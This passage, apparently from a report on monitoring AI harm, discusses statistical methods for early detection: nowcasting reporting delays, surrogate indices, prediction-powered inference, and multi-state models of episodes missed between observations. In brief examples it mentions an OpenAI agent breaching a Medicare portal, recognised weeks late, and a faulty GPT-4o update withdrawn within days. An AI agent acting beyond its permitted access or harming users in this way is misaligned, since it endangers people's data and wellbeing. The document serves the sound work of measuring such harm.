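Epidemiologists have tested such combinations on real data, and the gains were mostly smaller than in the worked example. Jahja and colleagues estimated daily COVID-19 infections with symptoms in all 50 US states and the 200 largest counties, from October 2020 to June 2021. Official case counts typically lagged behind symptoms by five to ten days. The researchers added three signals from medical insurance claims, one from a survey asking people about illness around them, and one from Google searches for loss of smell or taste. They converted each signal into an estimate of infections, made another estimate from past infections, and averaged the available estimates.

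The average was more accurate than the corrected case counts for infections up to six days old. At seven days they were about equal, and from eight days the corrected case counts alone were more accurate, because most of the relevant reports had arrived. The extra signals also made an estimate possible one day sooner. The average was rarely the best method for a given place and day, but it was never the worst. But the largest improvement came from processing the official counts more carefully, which stopped the estimates for the latest days from fluctuating widely.

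Bergström and colleagues tested whether admissions to intensive care could improve a nowcast of deaths in Sweden. They used earlier data to choose a lag of 14 days, then compared three models on 117 reporting dates between October 2020 and May 2021. When they added changes in admissions to a model based on recent deaths and reporting delays, its overall score improved by 3.9 per cent and the error of its central estimate fell by 1.0 per cent. Adding the number of reported cases did not help.

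A model that set the expected level of deaths from admissions, without the link to recent deaths, scored about 8 per cent worse than the one with no indicator. Its 95 per cent intervals contained the true figure only 88.5 per cent of the time. It was the best of the three until the end of 2020, but the relation between admissions and deaths changed after vaccination began, and from February to April 2021 the model did much worse than the others. The combined model also underestimated deaths in early January, but it recovered within about two weeks because it kept re-estimating the relation from new deaths.

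Halliday and colleagues came closer to testing two linked measures of harm in their Brazilian study. They nowcast the number of patients hospitalized with severe respiratory illness together with the number of those patients who tested positive for COVID-19. They ran the model for 20 dates between December 2021 and August 2024 in each of Brazil's 27 federative units, and compared it with separate models for the two series. The table gives the average error for the current week, in cases, assuming that positive tests entered the records as early as possible.

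| Model | All severe cases | COVID-positive cases |
|---|---|---|
| Widely used Bayesian method | 81.1 | 39.5 |
| Newer method, each series separately | 63.8 | 25.0 |
| Newer method, both series together | 57.3 | 26.5 |

Better modelling of trends and delays reduced the error for all severe cases by 21 per cent. Linking the two series reduced it by a further 10 per cent, but made the COVID-positive estimates 6 per cent worse. The researchers had expected linking to improve those estimates, since positive results need extra steps and often arrive later. They suggest that the smaller counts may have carried too weak a signal. Both series also came from the same patient records, so they weren't the independent sources that precision weighting assumes.

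Results from forecasting are mixed too. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, found that each of five extra signals improved forecasts of American case rates. The biggest gains came when cases were flat or falling, which is when warnings matter least, although Google searches also helped during rises. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* reports that adding case counts did not consistently improve forecasts of hospital admissions in California and Massachusetts. Trends in cases were only slightly ahead of trends in admissions.

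Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance*, explain why promising indicators often disappoint. An indicator may line up well with a later outcome in hindsight, yet add nothing to a forecast that already uses past values of that outcome. An indicator that does improve forecasts can still lose some or all of its lead to reporting delays. If it runs two weeks ahead of hospital admissions but takes a week to reach the analyst, only one week is left. Tests on cleaned, final data don't show this loss. Anyone testing an indicator of AI harm should therefore use only the data available on each past date, as McDonald's and Jahja's teams did for most of their signals.

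### Google Flu Trends and ARGO

The best-known failure of a fast indicator is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008. It used the volume of selected searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that involved flu-like illness. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) take one to three weeks to appear, so the searches seemed to offer a much faster estimate. In later years the estimates diverged badly from the official figures.

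In *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) attribute the failure to three flaws. Google did not use new CDC reports to correct the model during each flu season. It merged all the search terms into a single variable, so the model could not adapt when people changed how they searched. It also ignored the regular pattern of past flu seasons.

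Their replacement, ARGO, predicts the current week from past CDC figures and about a hundred separate search terms. Each week it re-estimates all the weights using the preceding two years of data and drops terms that no longer help. On average, only 14 terms remained. The table gives each method's typical error (root mean squared error) as a multiple of the error from repeating the previous week's official figure.

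| Method | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2012–13 flu season |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 4.45 |
| Past official figures only | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| Google Flu Trends plus past official figures | 0.91 | 1.28 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Google's indicator had more than twice the error of simply using last week's number as the estimate. Regularly correcting it against the late official figures removed most of the excess error, even with Google's merged search variable unchanged. The searches became useful when ARGO also weighted the search terms separately and added the seasonal pattern. Its error was about a third lower than that of a model using only recent official figures. These estimates were retrospective, but ARGO did about as well when the researchers gave it only the unrevised CDC reports available at the time.

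ARGO still made mistakes. In the 2012–13 season, an unprecedented surge of searches distorted its estimates, and it missed the peak by one week, compared with about four weeks for Google Flu Trends. When swine flu arrived in spring 2009, outside the normal season, data from past seasons made ARGO's estimate too low. ARGO corrected this the following week by giving more weight to searches.

The method recovered that quickly only because new official figures kept arriving. For a harm that takes two years to confirm, it could rely on a misleading indicator for two years before any outcome showed the error.

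### What a nowcast of AI incidents would need

The latest months in public databases of AI incidents are incomplete, like those in hospital data, because some reports have yet to arrive. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) says that there is no agreement on how to compare AI incident data over time and no validated method for monitoring AI after deployment. It proposes comparing trends in harm and in exposure between two periods, partly because trends are less sensitive to biases that stay constant. Late reporting can still distort this comparison, because it removes more harms from the recent period than from the earlier one.

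To correct for late reports, a database has to preserve the date when each incident first appeared in it. The Swedish researchers could measure delays because they compared successive published versions of the death counts. Halliday's team had no old versions, and the Brazilian records did not show when a positive test reached the national database, so the team had to run every analysis twice, under two assumptions about the delay. An AI incident database can easily avoid this problem by saving a dated copy every week.

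A single *F* for all incidents would probably be wrong. The closest parallel may be ACLED, a database of armed conflict compiled largely from media and local reports. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) finds that delays in ACLED's weekly releases for Africa differ substantially between countries. News-based AI databases favour dramatic events described in English, so a deepfake scandal in London may appear within days, while wrongful benefit decisions in a small country may take years to appear.

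The entries also have to describe harm on a similar scale. Mengesha and colleagues searched one database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but estimated that the twelve covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Some entries described one person, while others summarised statements about large numbers of users. Dividing twelve by *F* might predict how many entries will eventually appear for 2025, but it would be a poor guide to how many people were harmed, because one late entry could add thousands.

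### Legal deadlines and the reporting delay

Laws that require companies to report incidents could make delays shorter and more regular. Their effect depends on when the clock starts:

- Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident as soon as they establish a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limit is normally 15 days after they become aware of the incident, with shorter limits for deaths and some other cases.
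- California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours, again counted from when the developer knows of the incident.

The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026), so Article 73 will have little practical effect on those systems before then.

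All three deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, so they can shorten the time between recognition and report but not the time between harm and recognition. They will rarely start for a company that seldom searches its logs. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify Services Australia after documenting the breach. A 15-day limit would have cut that by at least two weeks, and a 72-hour limit by at least 26 days, but neither would have shortened the period of up to 54 days before OpenAI recognised the breach.

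The reporting duties cover only a small part of AI harm. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, the California and New York laws apply to a handful of developers and to catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. Neither law requires publication. Reports under the EU Act go to different authorities, and nobody is required to combine or publish them. Outsiders will therefore be unable to build a reporting triangle from these reports unless the authorities release the dates.

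A new reporting deadline also makes the old *F* wrong. Suppose 60 harms occur each month, and a reporting law raises the share recorded by the end of the month from 0.2 to 0.4. The database then holds 24 of that month's harms instead of 12. An analyst who still divides by 0.2 gets 120 and reports that harm has doubled, when companies are only reporting it sooner. The analyst has to estimate *F* again from incidents reported under the new rule, but for the first few months, late reports will still be arriving for nearly all of them.

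## Combining many early signals with few confirmed outcomes

A nowcast corrects a total, but companies usually have more detailed data. They may have an automated rating for every conversation, or a week of activity for every user, and confirmed outcomes for a small share of them. Two methods combine such data case by case. A *surrogate index* predicts a long-term outcome from short-term measurements, and analysts use the prediction in place of the outcome. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also uses predictions, but corrects them with known outcomes. The surrogate index can save far more time than PPI, but it can also be badly wrong without visible signs.

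### Using predictions in place of outcomes

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out the conditions under which a clinical trial could use an early measurement instead of the outcome doctors care about. The economist Susan Athey and her co-authors later proposed combining many short-term measurements into one prediction, because together they are more likely than a single measurement to capture the whole effect of a change. Many technology companies now use this method to judge product changes before the long-term results arrive.

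The calculation starts with past users whose outcomes are known. From their records, an analyst estimates μ(S, X), the average outcome of people with early signals S and background characteristics X. The company then gives a new version of its product to some users at random, leaves the rest on the old version, and records everyone's early signals. The estimated effect of the new version is:

average of μ(S, X) with the new version − average of μ(S, X) with the old version

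Suppose a company followed past users of its chatbot for six months. Of those with a flagged conversation in their first week, 20 per cent had confirmed harm, compared with 1 per cent of the others. In a new experiment, 6 per cent of the new version's users have a flagged conversation in the first week, compared with 4 per cent of the old version's. The index predicts harm to 2.14 per cent of the first group (0.06 × 20 + 0.94 × 1) and 1.76 per cent of the second. The company can therefore estimate after one week, instead of six months, that the new version increases the rate of harm by 0.38 percentage points.

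Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, list the assumptions that this shortcut needs:

- Unconfoundedness: nothing unmeasured affects both which version people get and what happens to them. Random assignment ensures this.
- Surrogacy: once the analyst knows a person's early signals and background, knowing which version the person used adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome.
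- Comparability: the relation between early signals and outcomes is the same in the past data as in the new experiment.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) applies the last two assumptions to price discounts for subscribers. One assumption is that a discount changes long-term revenue only through things the company measures early, such as how much subscribers read or watch. The other is that a given amount of early reading or watching predicts the same later revenue as it did in the past.

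### How the predictions go wrong

Surrogacy fails if some of the harm bypasses the early signals. Suppose the new chatbot also gives calm, plausible but wrong medical advice that the classifier never flags, so the rate of harm among unflagged users rises from 1 to 1.5 per cent. The true overall increase is then 0.85 percentage points, but the index still gives 0.38. Past data can't reveal the error, because they contain no outcomes for people who used the new version.

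The index can also fail when the whole effect passes through the signal. Suppose each extra daily hour of chatbot use raises a person's distress score by 1 point, and lonely people use the chatbot more and are also more distressed for other reasons. Past data might then show 2 more points of distress for each extra hour, so if a new version adds an hour of use, the index predicts a 2-point rise when the true rise is 1. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) gives the algebra for a case like this. Use is S = T + U and distress is Y = S + U, where T is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old, and U is loneliness. Under the old version S equals U, so Y = 2S. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) likewise warns that ignoring such hidden causes leads to overestimates of long-term effects.

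Noisy signals push the estimate the other way. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, consider *k* signals that all measure one hidden quantity, such as a user's satisfaction, with independent errors. On average, the index recovers this fraction of the true effect:

kσ_S² / (kσ_S² + σ_E²)

Here σ_S² is the variance of the hidden quantity and σ_E² is the variance of each signal's error. If the two are equal, one signal recovers half the effect, four recover 80 per cent and nine recover 90 per cent. Nine ratings from the same language model would probably recover less, because they would share many of the same errors.

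The confidence interval gives little protection against any of these errors. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a one-day workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants observed that a surrogate index often has a much narrower interval than the long-term outcome would, particularly when the early signals explain little of that outcome. A model with weak signals gives almost everyone the same prediction, and predictions that barely vary have a small standard error.

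### Learning from past experiments

Some companies avoid part of the problem by learning from experiments rather than from individual users. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) examined 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash and found evidence against both surrogacy and comparability. They instead treat each past experiment as one data point. To predict a new change's effect on day 55, they find the past experiments whose effects followed the course most similar to the new one's over the first 20 days, then fit a line from those experiments' early effects to their late ones.

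This approach needs many experiments, and chance differences between groups can distort its results. If one group happens to contain more active users, both its early signals and its long-term outcome will be higher, even if the product change did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues point out that analysts would therefore find strong relations between the estimated early and late effects even in experiments with no real effect. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random, then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

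An AI developer would also need past experiments that ran long enough to confirm harm, and most companies have run few long experiments. The most relevant cases tend to be missing, because teams stop experiments early when a change is obviously bad. As a result, companies have more evidence on how early signals predict benefits than on how they predict harm.

### Correcting predictions with known outcomes

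For a harm rate, the PPI formula is:

estimate = Ȳ_n + λ × (f̄_N − f̄_n)

Ȳ_n is the share of *n* reviewed cases in which reviewers confirmed harm. f̄_n is the average prediction for those cases, and f̄_N is the average prediction for *N* separate, unreviewed cases. The weight λ sets how much the predictions count, and the analyst ignores them when λ = 0. With λ = 1, the estimate is the average prediction for the unreviewed cases minus the average prediction error in the reviewed ones. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) calls this average error the *rectifier*.

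If the reviewed cases are a random sample of the same population, f̄_n and f̄_N differ only by chance. The bracket therefore averages zero for any fixed λ, and even a poor classifier adds no bias. A good classifier reduces the random error, because the bracket shows whether the reviewers happened to draw an unusually bad or unusually good sample. The weight that reduces the error most is:

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [Var(f) × (1 + n/N)]

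Suppose a classifier flags 4.0 per cent of 10,000 conversations. In a separate random sample of 500, human reviewers check every conversation:

| | Harm confirmed | No harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 13 | 9 | 22 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 476 | 478 |
| Total | 15 | 485 | 500 |

The reviewed sample alone gives a harm rate of 15/500, or 3.0 per cent, with a standard error of 0.76 percentage points. But the classifier flagged 4.4 per cent of this sample, compared with 4.0 per cent of the 10,000, so the sample probably contains slightly too many harmful conversations. The covariance is 13/500 − 0.030 × 0.044 = 0.0247, and the variance of the flags is 0.044 × 0.956 = 0.0421. Then:

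- λ = 0.0247 / (0.0421 × 1.05) ≈ 0.56
- estimate = 3.0 + 0.56 × (4.0 − 4.4) ≈ 2.8 per cent

The standard error falls to about 0.55 points. Without the classifier, reviewers would have had to check about 950 conversations to reach the same precision. Setting λ to 1 would have given an estimate of 2.6 per cent with a standard error of 0.69 points, so much of the gain comes from choosing λ well.

Running the classifier on another million conversations would lower the standard error only to 0.54, because the remaining error comes from the small number of reviews and from the classifier's mistakes. The two harmful conversations it missed matter a great deal because they are the only evidence of harm among unflagged conversations. At the same rate, the 9,600 unflagged conversations in the larger set would include about 40 harmful ones.

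If the 500 reviewed conversations are part of the 10,000, the two averages share cases, so the formulas change. Chen found that analysts who overlook this can report intervals that are too narrow. In one simulation that combined this mistake with a poorly chosen weight, nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 92.6 per cent of the time when half the outcomes were known, and 89.8 per cent when four-fifths were known. With 5 per cent known, the mistake made no visible difference.

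*Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) shows that PPI is closely related to older statistical work on surrogate outcomes, and uses the connection to improve PPI. Its method first *recalibrates* the predictions, replacing each with the average outcome of similar cases. In the example, a flag would become a 59 per cent chance of harm (13/22) and no flag a 0.4 per cent chance (2/478). With a single yes-or-no flag, λ already makes this adjustment. Recalibration adds precision when flags are more reliable in some settings than in others, for instance if reviewers confirm 80 per cent of flags on medical advice but only 10 per cent of those on fiction.

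### Seven methods on simulated data

The surrogate index and PPI can give the same estimate of a single harm rate. If the analyst learns the relation between flags and harm from the 500 reviewed conversations and applies it to the 10,000, the predicted rate is also 2.8 per cent. The two methods diverge when the company compares two versions of a product, because the surrogate index uses one relation for both versions, while PPI measures the prediction error under each version separately.

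Chen tested seven methods for this kind of comparison on eleven simulated designs, repeating each up to 2,000 times. Most designs had 10,000 participants, with the long-term outcome known for 20 per cent of them. The table covers the design in which some of the effect bypasses the early signal, except that the typical error is for the case with no bypass, where the true effect is 0.150. *Coverage* is how often a 95 per cent interval contains the true effect, so it should be close to 95 per cent.

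| Method | Typical error | Coverage, no bypass | Coverage, 20% bypasses | Coverage, 40% bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.071 | 95.0 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| One signal times a conversion factor | 0.028 | 90.8 | 81.9 | 5.7 |
| Surrogate index | 0.025 | 94.8 | 68.2 | 2.1 |
| Signals weighted by past experiments | 0.023 | 94.7 | 66.4 | 0.9 |
| PPI with the best weight | 0.051 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
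| AIPW | 0.051 | 95.3 | 95.6 | 95.6 |

Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) is closely related to PPI, but gives more weight to known outcomes that were less likely to become known. The seventh method is a hybrid that gives more weight to the surrogate index when it agrees with PPI, and more to PPI when they differ. With no bypass, the hybrid had roughly half the error of using known outcomes alone, but with a 20 per cent bypass, it underestimated the effect by 8.4 per cent.

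The other designs mostly showed the same pattern. The surrogate index stayed accurate with three signals or with a curved relation between signal and outcome. It failed when the signal predicted the outcome better in some groups than in others, or when the relation had changed since the index was built. PPI's coverage stayed close to 95 per cent in all these designs.

Chen also measured the time saved in a simulation where 10,000 people join over four weeks and each outcome takes two weeks to arrive, so waiting for every outcome takes six weeks. At week 2.5, PPI was as precise as known outcomes alone would be at about week 3, a saving of roughly half a week. The surrogate index at week 2.5 was slightly more precise than the full set of outcomes at week 6, a saving of three and a half weeks, but only because Chen had built the simulation so that every effect on the outcome went through the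 signal.

One safeguard is to compute both estimates and distrust the index if they differ by more than chance would explain. Chen tested this check and found that it usually missed the problem. When 20 per cent of the effect bypassed the signal, the index's coverage fell to 68 per cent, but the check raised a warning in only 13.6 per cent of repetitions. When between about 9 and 37 per cent of the effect bypassed the signal, coverage was below 90 per cent and the check gave no warning in more than half of repetitions.

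Raising the number of participants to 100,000 changed that range to between 3 and 16 per cent. A larger sample makes a small discrepancy easier to detect, but it also narrows the index's interval, so a smaller discrepancy can leave the true value outside it.

### Two marketing experiments

Chen repeated the comparison on real data from the Hillstrom experiment, in which a retailer sent marketing emails to a random two-thirds of 64,000 customers. The early signal was a visit to the website and the outcome was a purchase. Both were recorded over the same two weeks, so Chen could test how well the methods used one event to predict another, but not how they handled a real delay. In each of 500 runs, Chen hid a random 80 per cent of the purchase records and checked how closely each method reproduced the result from the full data.

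The surrogate index underestimated the effect by 24.9 per cent, and its 95 per cent intervals contained the true figure only 7.2 per cent of the time. The emails raised the share of customers who visited by 6.1 points, and about 6.2 per cent of all visitors bought something, which implies a rise of 0.37 points in the share of customers who bought. The true rise was 0.50 points, because visitors who had received an email were also more likely to buy (6.4 per cent, against 5.4 per cent of other visitors). This one-point difference was enough to make the index unreliable, but the check for disagreement gave a warning in only 11 per cent of the splits.

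PPI had almost no bias, but its typical error was only 3 per cent smaller than that of an estimate from the known purchases alone. Most visitors bought nothing, so knowing who had visited did little to predict who would buy. PPI remained accurate here by making very little use of the signal, and it would have saved almost no time.

The second dataset, from the advertising company Criteo, covers almost 14 million people. Only about 3 in 1,000 of those eligible to see the advertisements made a purchase, compared with about 2 in 1,000 of the rest. Chen drew smaller samples from the dataset to study the same problem at different scales. The table gives percentages.

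| People in the sample | Coverage, surrogate index | Coverage, PPI | Samples in which the check raised a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 84.7 | 89.7 | 27.0 |
| 30,000 | 66.0 | 85.0 | 19.7 |
| 100,000 | 18.3 | 93.7 | 20.3 |
| 300,000 | 0 | 95.0 | 21.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 92.0 | 56.0 |
| 3,000,000 | 0 | 96.7 | 100 |

When outcomes are chosen at random, PPI fails most clearly at 30,000 people, where its coverage is 85.0 per cent. Only 15 per cent of people were in the comparison group, and a fifth of the outcomes were known. That leaves about 900 people in the comparison group with known outcomes, and an average of fewer than two purchases in total among them. The usual formula for a confidence interval is unreliable with so few events.

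Serious harms from AI systems may be rarer still. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 500 has a 95 per cent chance of containing no harmful conversations. In such a sample, the covariance and λ would both be zero, and PPI would give an estimated harm rate of zero with a standard error of zero. Chen therefore advises analysts to count the confirmed events in each group, not the people, before relying on the interval.

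Better signals could reduce the surrogate index's bias, but only if they capture the part of the effect that the existing signals miss. Chen built a simulation from the Criteo data and added a measure of engagement to the record of visits. When the new signal captured all of the missing effect, the bias almost disappeared. When it captured half, the index was still 31.5 per cent too low, and the check raised a warning less than 6 per cent of the time. A signal unrelated to the missing effect left the bias at 63.5 per cent. A company monitoring for harm should therefore ask how a new version could hurt someone without changing any of the signals the company measures.

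### Why the first known outcomes are unrepresentative

The tests on marketing data hid outcomes at random, which simulates scarce outcomes but not late ones. When outcomes are late, the first to become known are those of the earliest users, who may differ from later users. For example, people who try a new medical chatbot in its first week may be younger and more sceptical than those who arrive after an advertising campaign, and the product may have changed in between.

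Chen simulated this by making outcomes known only for the first 20 per cent of people to join. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true effect across everyone.

| What changes as people join | Which outcomes are known | Known outcomes only | Surrogate index | PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Earliest 20% | +2.8 | +0.2 | +2.6 |
| The kind of people | Earliest 20% | −46.7 | +0.3 | −5.0 |
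| The effect itself | Earliest 20% | −34.2 | −40.0 | −33.6 |
| The effect itself | Random 20% | −2.3 | −39.5 | −1.9 |

When only the mix of users changed, using predictions removed most of the error. The relation between a user's characteristics, early signals and outcome stayed the same, so the analyst could learn it from early users and apply it to later ones. The surrogate index did better than PPI in this case because PPI still relied partly on outcomes from the early users, who were unrepresentative.

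Neither method worked when the effect grew over time in a way that the early signal did not capture. PPI's intervals then contained the true effect only 57 per cent of the time. PPI was accurate in the same simulation when the known outcomes came from a random sample, so the error came entirely from whose outcomes were known.

Chen recommends comparing the characteristics and early signals of people who joined at different times. This can reveal that different kinds of people have joined, but it cannot rule out a change in how the product affects users. If a change in the product's effect is plausible, analysts should report the estimate as applying only to early users.

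A company may learn of an injury on the day it happens, but it can confirm that a user was not harmed within 90 days only after the 90 days have passed. Suppose 1,000 people start using a product today and 10 are injured in the first month. At the end of that month, the 10 injuries are the only known outcomes, so the harm rate calculated from known outcomes is 100 per cent. To avoid this error, an analyst estimating the 90-day rate has to leave out everyone whose 90 days have not ended, including the 10 people known to be injured. Those 10 reports are still evidence that harm has occurred.

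### Agreement on launch decisions

Companies that run thousands of experiments a year are more positive about early signals than Chen's simulations would suggest. Participants in the platform workshop largely agreed that early and long-term effects rarely go in opposite directions, though they knew of exceptions. They also thought that the simplest surrogate, the short-term value of the long-term measure itself, is often hard to improve on. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix in which 95 per cent of decisions about whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months.

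This is consistent with Chen, because a launch decision depends mainly on whether an effect is positive and clearly different from zero. An estimate of the wrong size can therefore lead to the same decision. At Pinterest, a notification badge raised the number of daily users by 7 per cent at first but by 2.5 per cent in the long run. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. The decision might have been the same at either date, but a regulator who needs to know how many people a product has injured could not accept an error of that size. Sigerson and colleagues note that agreement on decisions may be an easier standard to meet than accuracy.

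Agreement can also be high when the early data miss the cases that matter most. Suppose 10 of 200 product changes cause harm that appears only after the first two weeks, and the early data miss all 10. If the decisions agree on the other 190, the overall agreement is 95 per cent. Nothing suggests this happened at Netflix, but the agreement figure alone could not rule it out. Short experiments also include too many heavy users and may leave out people who were not active during the test, including some who stopped using the product after a bad experience.

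One of Chen's simulations shows how different the two standards can be. In it, a company runs 200 small experiments and launches every change with a clearly positive estimate. Using known outcomes alone, the company lost 84 per cent of the benefit that perfect decisions would have brought. It lost 74 per cent with PPI and only 40 per cent with the surrogate index, whose greater precision let it recognise more of the good changes.

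Chen then altered a tenth of the experiments so that the early signal pointed the wrong way. The surrogate index still lost less of the possible benefit, 55 per cent compared with 72 per cent for PPI. But with the index, the company now launched about three harmful changes for every 200 experiments, roughly nine times as many as with PPI.

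## When harm begins and ends between observations

In Chen's simulation, a record of whether a customer bought something stays true however late it arrives. Many harms are less permanent. A user made anxious by a chatbot may recover within weeks, and another who tells a researcher she feels fine may become anxious the next day. The *harm state* is whether a person or system is currently being harmed. Because it can change in either direction, an accurate record of someone's state three months ago may be a poor guide to their state today.

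### How fast an old observation loses value

The simplest model has two states, harmed and unharmed, and two constant rates. People enter the harmed state at rate *a* and leave it at rate *b*. Take an invented companion chatbot that makes some of its users severely anxious, with *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.5 a month. An unharmed user has about a 5 per cent chance of becoming anxious within a month, and an episode of anxiety lasts 1/*b*, or two months, on average. In the long run, the share of users in the harmed state settles at:

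p = a / (a + b) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 9.1 per cent

Clinicians interview a sample of users and diagnose them accurately, but the results take three months to reach the company. The correlation between a user's state now and the same user's state *d* months ago is:

exp(−(a + b)d)

At three months this is exp(−1.65), or 0.192. Someone who was in the harmed state at the interview has a chance of p + (1 − p) × 0.192, or 27 per cent, of being in it now. For someone who was not, the chance is p − p × 0.192, or 7 per cent.

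| Age of the interview | Correlation with the present | Chance of harm now, if harmed then | Chance of harm now, if unharmed then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.58 | 62% | 4% |
| 3 months | 0.19 | 27% | 7% |
| 6 months | 0.04 | 12% | 9% |
| 12 months | 0.001 | 9% | 9% |

For a user with no interview, the company's best guess would be 9 per cent, so a year-old diagnosis adds nothing.

A leading indicator can update an old diagnosis. For example, an automated rating of this week's conversations might have a sensitivity of 0.7 (it flags 70 per cent of users in the harmed state) and a specificity of 0.9 (it leaves 90 per cent of the others unflagged). A flag is then 0.7/0.1, or 7, times as likely for a harmed user as for an unharmed one, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds of harm by 7. This raises the chance of harm from 27 to about 72 per cent for users who were anxious three months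 ago, and from 7 to about 36 per cent for users who were well. For a flagged user with no interview, the chance would be 41 per cent. An interview with a correlation of only 0.19 can therefore still determine whether a flagged user is more likely than not to need help.

The old interviews are more reliable as an estimate of how many users are harmed. As long as *a* and *b* stay constant, about 9.1 per cent of users are in the harmed state every month, so January's figure is still right in April, although many of the individuals are different. But a company monitors its chatbot to find out whether the rates have changed, and January's interviews can't show whether an update doubled *a* in March.

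Even interviews with no delay would understate the change at first, because the share of users in the harmed state rises gradually. It would reach 12.5 per cent after one month and eventually approach 16.7 per cent. The number of new episodes doubles immediately, so interviewers who ask when the anxiety began can detect the rise sooner than those who ask only whether it is present.

### Episodes that begin and end unseen

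Getting results faster does not help with harm that is over before anyone asks about it. If the company interviews every user every six months, it misses any episode that starts after one interview and ends before the next. When episodes start at random times and people recover at a constant rate *b*, the share missed with *T* months between interviews is:

1 − (1 − exp(−bT)) / (bT)

| Time between interviews | Episodes missed |
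|---|---|
| 1 week | 6% |
| 1 month | 21% |
| 3 months | 48% |
| 6 months | 68% |
| 12 months | 83% |

With 10,000 users, the chatbot would cause about 5,450 episodes a year, and six-monthly interviews would miss about 3,730 of them, or 68 per cent. The interviews are more likely to catch long episodes, so the ones they catch last 3.7 months on average, compared with 1.2 months for the ones they miss. A company that studied only the cases it found would therefore think that the average episode lasts almost twice as long as it does. Because the missed episodes are short, they account for only 42 per cent of the total time that users spend in the harmed state.

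A short episode can do permanent damage. *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation*, a study of psychotherapy outpatients, describes a theory in which an acute crisis may precede a suicidal act by only hours or minutes. Weekly interviews would miss nearly all crises of that length.

A system can also be harmful for only a short time. OpenAI began withdrawing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, so an audit on one fixed day each month, however accurate, would probably have missed the faulty version.

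An episode missed between observations can be recovered later only if it left a trace. OpenAI could reconstruct its agent's visit to the Medicare portal weeks later because it had kept the logs. If there are no logs, an interviewer can ask users about the entire past six months, and some will remember, but memory is a weak substitute. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a review of 23 studies that questioned people repeatedly in daily life, concludes that suicidal thoughts vary greatly over time, in ways that retrospective questionnaires struggle to capture. People also can't report a harm they never noticed, such as a chatbot's bad advice that cost them money for a month.

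### Rates that spaced observations cannot settle

The formula for missed episodes requires *b*, but six-monthly interviews provide very little information about it. The table compares three chatbots that would produce nearly the same interview data.

| Onset rate *a*, per month | Recovery rate *b*, per month | Average episode | Share harmed at any interview | Share of those still or again harmed six months later | Episodes a year per 1,000 users |
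|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 2 months | 9.1% | 12.4% | 545 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 month | 9.1% | 9.2% | 1,091 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 days | 9.1% | 9.1% | 5,455 |

The company can estimate the ratio of *a* to *b* from interviews, because that ratio determines the share of users in the harmed state. It can estimate the two rates themselves only from how often the same people are in that state at two consecutive interviews. Among 1,000 users, about 91 would be anxious at the first interview. About 11 of those 91 would also be anxious at the second interview if they used the first chatbot, and about 8 if they used the second, a difference no bigger than chance variation. To tell the second chatbot from the third, the company would need to interview roughly 2 million users, even though the third causes five times as many episodes.

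In this model, enough data would eventually give the answer, but in a model with three or more states, even unlimited data may not. For example, at one particular interval between interviews, people who move from state 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 produce exactly the same results as people who move in the opposite direction at the same speed.

The interval between observations can greatly affect estimates of how long a state lasts. In *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking*, Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues (2023) followed 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for 42 days and collected 20,255 answers. They asked some questions hours apart and others in bursts, ten minutes apart for an hour. They estimated that a state of severe suicidal desire lasted 9.5 hours based on the widely spaced answers, but 1.4 hours based on the bursts.

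The shorter figure is probably closer to the truth, because answers given hours apart can't show that a state ended within an hour. It may still be somewhat too short, since a careless answer in the middle of a burst can look like a recovery followed by a relapse. An analyst with only the first set of answers would have had no sign that the estimate was almost seven times the other one.

### Multi-state models

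The crudest way to fill the gap between two observations is to assume that nothing changed. *Exchangeable, Markov multi-state survival process* (2018) cites a study of liver cirrhosis that did this, using a method called "last observation carried forward". If the company running the companion chatbot kept listing a user as anxious for the six months between interviews, it would be right only 36 per cent of the time.

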